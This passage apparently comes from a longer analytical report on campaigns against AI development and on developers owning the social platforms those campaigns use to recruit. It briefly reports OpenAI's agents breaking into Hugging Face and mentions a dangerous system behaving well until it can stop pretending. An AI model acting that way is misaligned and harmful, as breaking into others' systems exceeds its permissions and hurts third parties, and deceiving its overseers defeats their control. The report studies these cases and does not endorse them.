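Defenders of the platforms deny the second premise, saying that competition, law and public exposure already keep owners in check. Users unhappy with X can move to Bluesky or Threads, and a campaign can post on several services at once. But a user who moves alone leaves most of their audience behind, and Bond and colleagues' results suggest that the friends left behind are the people most likely to get that user to act. Threads also belongs to Meta, so moving there means switching from one AI developer's platform to another's.

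Law constrains owners more in Europe than in the United States. When a platform removes or demotes a user's post for breaking the law or the platform's rules, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user reasons. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the United States, the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to display are generally protected speech. That protects both owners and users from legislators, because a government that could dictate what people see would have even more power over them than a platform's owner does.

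Public exposure works well against removals, advertising rules and other visible acts, such as the suspension of the journalists in 2022. It does little about ranking and recommendation, where the owner has the most power and outsiders see the least, because someone has to discover a change before anyone can object to it.

A harder objection is that the argument also seems to apply to newspaper owners, who have always decided which campaigns to cover. Few people think that owning a newspaper is wrong in itself. But a newspaper's readers can all see what it printed, while each user of a platform sees a different feed, and newspapers never carried most of their readers' conversations with one another. These differences suggest that the wrong lies less in ownership than in power that nobody can inspect or contest, so selling a platform to someone with no interest in AI would leave that power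 in place. Independent audits and a right of appeal against lost visibility would reduce the owner's power, as would letting campaigns take their followers' contact details when they leave.

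## Organising against AI development on platforms that AI developers own

A campaign against AI development may have to recruit supporters on a platform owned by a company it wants to stop. Elon Musk controls X and SpaceXAI, Alphabet owns YouTube and Google DeepMind, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp and trains the Muse models. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg can each decide both how fast their companies train models and what their feeds show.

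OpenAI and Anthropic don't own a large social platform, but some of their backers and suppliers have ties to one. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, also owns LinkedIn. Oracle sells computing capacity to OpenAI. It also backs the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, as McKay (2026) notes in *All the Major Social Media Networks Are Reportedly Refusing Ads for 'Musk'*. Microsoft and Oracle could also lose money if AI development slowed, so a campaign that moves from Facebook to TikTok is still on a service with ties to the industry.

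### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries, wants developers to stop training the most advanced systems until they can do so safely. On 28 February 2026 its British branch and several other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest yet to focus on AI. The marchers asked chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. A chief executive would give up little by doing so, but in an assurance game it might make rivals slightly more willing to hold back.

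Another group, Stop The AI Race, wants the United States and China to agree a treaty against superintelligence. According to Zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), about 150 people joined its rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November, and the group had announced gatherings in about 20 cities. One protester, a former software engineer, agreed with the developers that any company or country slowing down alone falls behind, and concluded that only a treaty would work.

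Pull the Plug, which began in January 2026, prefers to disrupt industry events. It has about 300 members, according to a *Guardian* report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. In September a member climbed on a chair at a London conference and denounced the speakers' industry. The outburst drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, and *The Washington Post* covered it. A group this small relies on Instagram, and therefore on Meta, to reach people far beyond its membership.

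Pause groups depend less on these platforms for coordination. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* listed protests that PauseAI and its partners had planned in six countries for October 2023. It linked only to Facebook event pages for San Francisco and Boston, but to separate sign-up forms for some other cities. For the February 2026 march, PauseAI took registrations on Luma, an events site that no frontier developer owns.

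These groups are still small. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster. Starting from 300 marchers in February 2026, that would take almost seven years, much longer than many campaigners think they have. At that rate, about 700 people would be marching by November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds" at that month's march, which is too vague to test the projection. The marchers have not yet won the pause they want. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports one in principle, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, but he has not committed his company to it.

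### Campaigns against data centres

Local campaigns have achieved more. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, the city council unanimously suspended new data centre developments until the end of 2026, and backers withdrew the second phase of a project involving Meta, Native News Online reported. Meta continued to promote the project, promising $25 million for infrastructure.

Most local opponents are worried about water, electricity, noise or secrecy, not superintelligence. In El Paso, Texas, a coalition held a block party in July 2026 to protest against a Meta data centre already under construction. Its organisers want a city moratorium and a state ban. One of them told KVIA, in *Locals send message to Meta, 'get out of our town'* (2026), that they were becoming more connected to other communities fighting the company. Those connections matter for the pace of AI because a developer that one town rejects can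 usually build in another, but refusals by many towns could make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

Some opponents of data centres organise on Facebook, which Meta owns. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reports that opponents of a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, Ohio, used a local Facebook group, and that more than 2,500 people signed an online petition. Residents near Temple, Texas, were still promoting petitions on Facebook when Meta's data centre there opened, according to KXXV's *Meta's Temple data center goes live amid community concerns over water use*. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, opponents put their petition, *Fight Meta’s $1B Data Center in Wisconsin*, on Change.org, which no AI developer owns.

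Some Facebook pages that oppose data centres don't come from real local campaigns. A Missouri Times editorial, *Who Is Behind Missouri's Anti-Data Center Fake Facebook Pages?* (2026), complained about anonymous pages that claim to represent farmers and residents but never identify them. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* reports that Facebook content farms, which post whatever attracts attention, now spread AI-generated images opposing data centres. Meta would have a legitimate reason to remove fake pages, so if it also removed a genuine campaign, outsiders might not be able to tell whether this was a mistake or suppression.

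Meta has also answered its opponents publicly. Green America's *META's RUSH TO AI*, which opposes the company's plans, reports that Meta spent $6 million on adverts featuring an Iowa town with a data centre. In October, Meta published *Debunking the Biggest Data Center Myths* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* reported that an earlier campaign promoted an optimistic alternative to what a spokesperson called "AI doomers". Any company may argue its case, but Meta can also run its own adverts on Facebook and Instagram, where a campaign would have to pay for space.

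### Boycotts, petitions and unions

A consumer boycott can punish one developer and help another. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, some people apparently switched from ChatGPT to Claude, giving another frontier developer more customers. A boycott meant to slow the whole industry would have to persuade people to use less AI, which is harder than persuading them to change apps.

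Petitions have attracted far more people than marches. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. More than 100,000 people signed. Signing takes a minute, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than marching. But organisers who collect email addresses can contact their supporters again without relying on a social media feed.

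Trade unions have the most experience of winning limits on AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting agreement, studios can't require writers to use AI tools and must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers. The union already had its members' contact details and could organise on picket lines. It won limits on how studios use AI but did not ask developers to stop building it.

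The table compares the five kinds of opposition. The last column is a rough judgement based on these examples, because nobody has measured where most of the groups' supporters came from.

| Opposition | Main goal | How it finds people | How it coordinates | Dependence on developers' platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and ban groups | A halt to frontier training, or a treaty | Social media clips, news coverage, street protests | Sign-up pages, meetings | High for recruiting, low for coordinating |
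| Data centre campaigns | A local refusal or moratorium | Neighbours, Facebook groups, petitions | Council meetings, Facebook, websites | Moderate |
| Consumer boycotts | To punish a company for its conduct | Social media and news coverage | Little coordination needed | High |
| Petitions | A public show of support | Well-known signatories, news coverage, shared links | Email | Moderate |
| Trade unions | Control over AI at work | Workplaces | Meetings, email, picket lines | Low |

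### Restrictions on record

There appears to be no well-documented case of a platform removing a campaign, lowering its reach or refusing its adverts because it opposed AI development. The nearest claim comes from Catharina Doria, who teaches about AI safety. She says in *AI ethicist with 580k followers says Meta's AI deactivated her Instagram account* that Meta disabled one of her accounts for breaking its community standards and never explained how she had broken them. Nobody appears to have confirmed her claim independently, and nothing in it shows that Meta acted because of her views on AI.

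However, Meta has openly removed adverts that threatened its own interests. After a California jury found that social media could be addictive, law firms advertised on Facebook and Instagram for clients who said the platforms had harmed them as children. Axios found more than a dozen such adverts that Meta had taken down, according to Social Media Today's *Meta removes ads that encourage litigation against the company*. Meta relied on a clause in its terms about "adverse legal or regulatory impacts to Meta". A law slowing AI development could also count as an adverse regulatory impact, so Meta might be able to refuse a pause campaign's adverts under the same clause, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

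*The Hollywood Reporter* reported on 25 September 2026 that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X had all refused to run the trailer for a documentary about Musk as a paid advert. Meta called its refusal an error the next day, and YouTube blamed an automated restriction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta and YouTube Reverse Course, Will Run Ads for Alex Gibney's 'Musk'*. Both then accepted the adverts. The distributor's earlier appeals had failed, so press attention may have prompted the reversals, and a residents' group in Piqua could not count on the same attention.

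Companies often blame errors when they restrict political groups. Meta did this in autumn 2026 after restricting the No Kings protest coalition, a US Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. In March of that year, X said that a faulty spam filter had wrongly suspended accounts for about 12 hours, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026*. These explanations are plausible, because automated systems review enormous numbers of accounts, but they are hard for outsiders to disprove.

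Governments can pressure platforms too. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Meta removed a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in October 2025, after the US Department of Justice contacted the company. A government that wanted AI development to continue could make a similar request about people who disrupt industry events.

### How to find out

A list of restricted accounts could show that opponents of AI have a problem on a platform, but not that the platform treats them unfairly, because other movements may have the problem just as badly. *Meta is Removing Abortion Advocates' Accounts Without Warning* (Femia, 2025) describes cases that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected from just one movement. In one case, Meta disabled the Instagram account of Women Help Women for breaking its rules on "guns, drugs, and other restricted goods", though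 the organisation says it uses the account only to discuss safe abortion.

Researchers would therefore need to know how often each platform restricts comparable groups. Suppose a platform wrongly restricts 2% of all political pages in a year. At that rate, it would wrongly restrict about four of 200 pages opposing AI development. If it had restricted 20, it would need to explain the difference.

Each platform could publish how many restrictions it imposed by topic and, for each restriction, the rule it applied, whether a person or an automated system decided, and how long any appeal took. In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board found that the company's account suspensions lacked transparency and consistency, according to Notebookcheck. To reveal hidden changes to ranking, platforms would also have to publish how many people saw each post, alongside figures for similar posts on other subjects.

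Outside researchers could test whether a platform rejects adverts against AI development more often than other political adverts, without needing the platform's help. They could submit matched adverts, half asking for a pause in AI development and half for an equally controversial policy. If the platform normally rejected 10% of political adverts but rejected 20% of those about AI, about 200 adverts of each kind would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to vary the wording and the accounts, because an automated filter that rejected one advert might reject every copy of it.

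### Reasons to doubt that owners suppress these campaigns

Much of the evidence about campaigns against AI development suggests that platforms have helped them. Pull the Plug reached a huge audience on Instagram, and Meta's opponents organise on Facebook. The platforms could still have quietly reduced the reach of these campaigns' posts, but they did not come close to blocking them completely.

Owners also compete, so X might host a campaign against Meta's data centres. But the documentary about Musk met obstacles on his rivals' services as well as his own. In 2025, according to messages described by Social Media Today, Zuckerberg told Musk that Meta's staff were on alert to remove content that threatened members of Musk's government cost-cutting team or published their private details. The exchange shows that rival owners sometimes discuss what to take down, though it isn't evidence of political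 censorship, because such content may have been illegal.

Some of these owners have supported slower AI development. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and endorsed Amodei's September essay, so suppressing people who ask for something similar would make him look hypocritical. But an owner may welcome a slowdown that applies to everyone while disliking protesters who want to shut down his own company.

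Organisers can also do a lot without the feeds. The February march in London ended in a church hall, where dozens of people discussed strategy in what Real Media called a model people's assembly. New campaigns still need feeds to find supporters, so AI developers' ownership of the platforms puts these movements' growth at risk. So far, though, there is little evidence that it explains why they are still small.

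### Pressure from inside the companies

AI developers need their employees to train models, which gives employees power that protesters lack. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Employees can therefore change what a company does, but the change may not last after the pressure fades.

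Staff at frontier developers are already somewhat organised. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. They could reach colleagues at work without a public feed. But employers control many of the tools that staff use to talk to each other, so employees who want to plan a strike may have more to fear from using a company chat system than from how Facebook ranks posts.

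Shares give employees a reason not to use this power. An employee with $4 million in company stock would lose $400,000 on paper if a pause cut the share price by 10%, and might lose any unvested shares if fired. Outside protesters don't face these risks. But employees also know more about the models, so their warnings may carry more weight when they speak against their financial interest.

The two kinds of pressure reinforce each other. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. This suggests that a credible insider who resigns publicly can bring in more recruits than an accident, though one week at one organisation isn't much evidence, and the earlier incident had probably made people more receptive.

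People in the AI industry also fund some of the campaigns against it. Pull the Plug's organisers say that an anonymous person who works in the industry funds the group, and technology insiders fund several similar campaigns. This support may reflect real alarm among people who understand the technology. It also makes the groups partly dependent on money from the industry they oppose, and when a donor is anonymous, it is harder for supporters to judge whether the money influences which companies a group targets.

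### Strategies for a ban

Campaigners who want more than a temporary pause have to explain how a ban could come about and last. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, considers a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. It might allow today's systems and prohibit anything more powerful, but that line would be hard to draw. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would give up far more. Governments could enforce a ban through a treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling specialised AI chips. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, would also help.

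They identify three obstacles to a ban. People don't agree that AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want its benefits, and each competitor gains from racing while everyone shares the risk. A ban also becomes harder as people come to depend on AI. The routes they describe include public reflection, with the abolition of slavery as a possible precedent; AI systems themselves persuading people to stop; and an accident or near-accident that serves as a warning.

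The case for relying on accidents runs as follows:

1. Humanity may need a lasting ban on research into very powerful AI.
2. People are unlikely to support one until they have seen AI do serious harm.
3. Preventing smaller accidents therefore makes a ban less likely.
4. So people who want a ban should put effort into using accidents to win support, and work that only prevents accidents may backfire.

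In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious harm now for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning if a dangerous system behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility afterwards.

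Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want people to be ready to push for new policy after an accident. That answers the charge that they would cause harm deliberately, since a fire safety campaigner may demand better laws after a fire without having wanted it. But if preventing small accidents makes a ban less likely, people who want a ban still have some reason to put less effort into prevention. Campaigners could resolve that tension by preventing the accidents they can and preparing to respond to the rest.

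The attack on Hugging Face was a partial test of this strategy. Cappelen and his co-authors thought an accident would be more persuasive if it was large, if AI had clearly caused it and if a small change to the system could not easily have prevented it. OpenAI's agents clearly caused the attack, but nobody was known to have died, and OpenAI treated it as a fixable security problem. The attack led to volunteers, pauses and more calls for regulation, but no ban.

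Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build a movement around lost jobs. They argue that rapid automation would be harder to dismiss as a technical fault and would bring in unions and small businesses that have shown little interest in AI safety. If jobs disappeared gradually, workers might blame themselves, but a sudden shock would give them a common cause. They therefore suggest that people who want a ban might at first have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as income support.

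Sterri and Skjelbred call speeding up job losses ethically dubious but less objectionable than relying on accidents, because society generally lets companies replace workers with machines. They admit that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements, increase international tension and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. If one part of the AI safety community sped up job losses while another recruited the people who lost them, the community would also have to hide the plan from the workers whose help it needed. A union that discovered the plan would have good reason to end the alliance.

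Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest over jobs has often led to permanent bans. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol, a rule the three philosophers trace partly to fears about automation, but such cases are rare. Angry workers in the United States would have little influence on China, and a country that refused to join a ban could grow faster than countries that joined. Rapid automation might make a ban harder, since businesses that relied on AI would resist giving it up.

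A campaign can call for a treaty without waiting for accidents or unemployment. Stop The AI Race is doing so now, and in May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty modelled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This approach is close to the route of public reflection. It avoids the ethical problems of using accidents or unemployment, but it requires many people to take seriously a danger that most have not experienced. It also depends more than the other routes on open public argument, so it would be harmed most if the owners of large platforms ever used their power against it.
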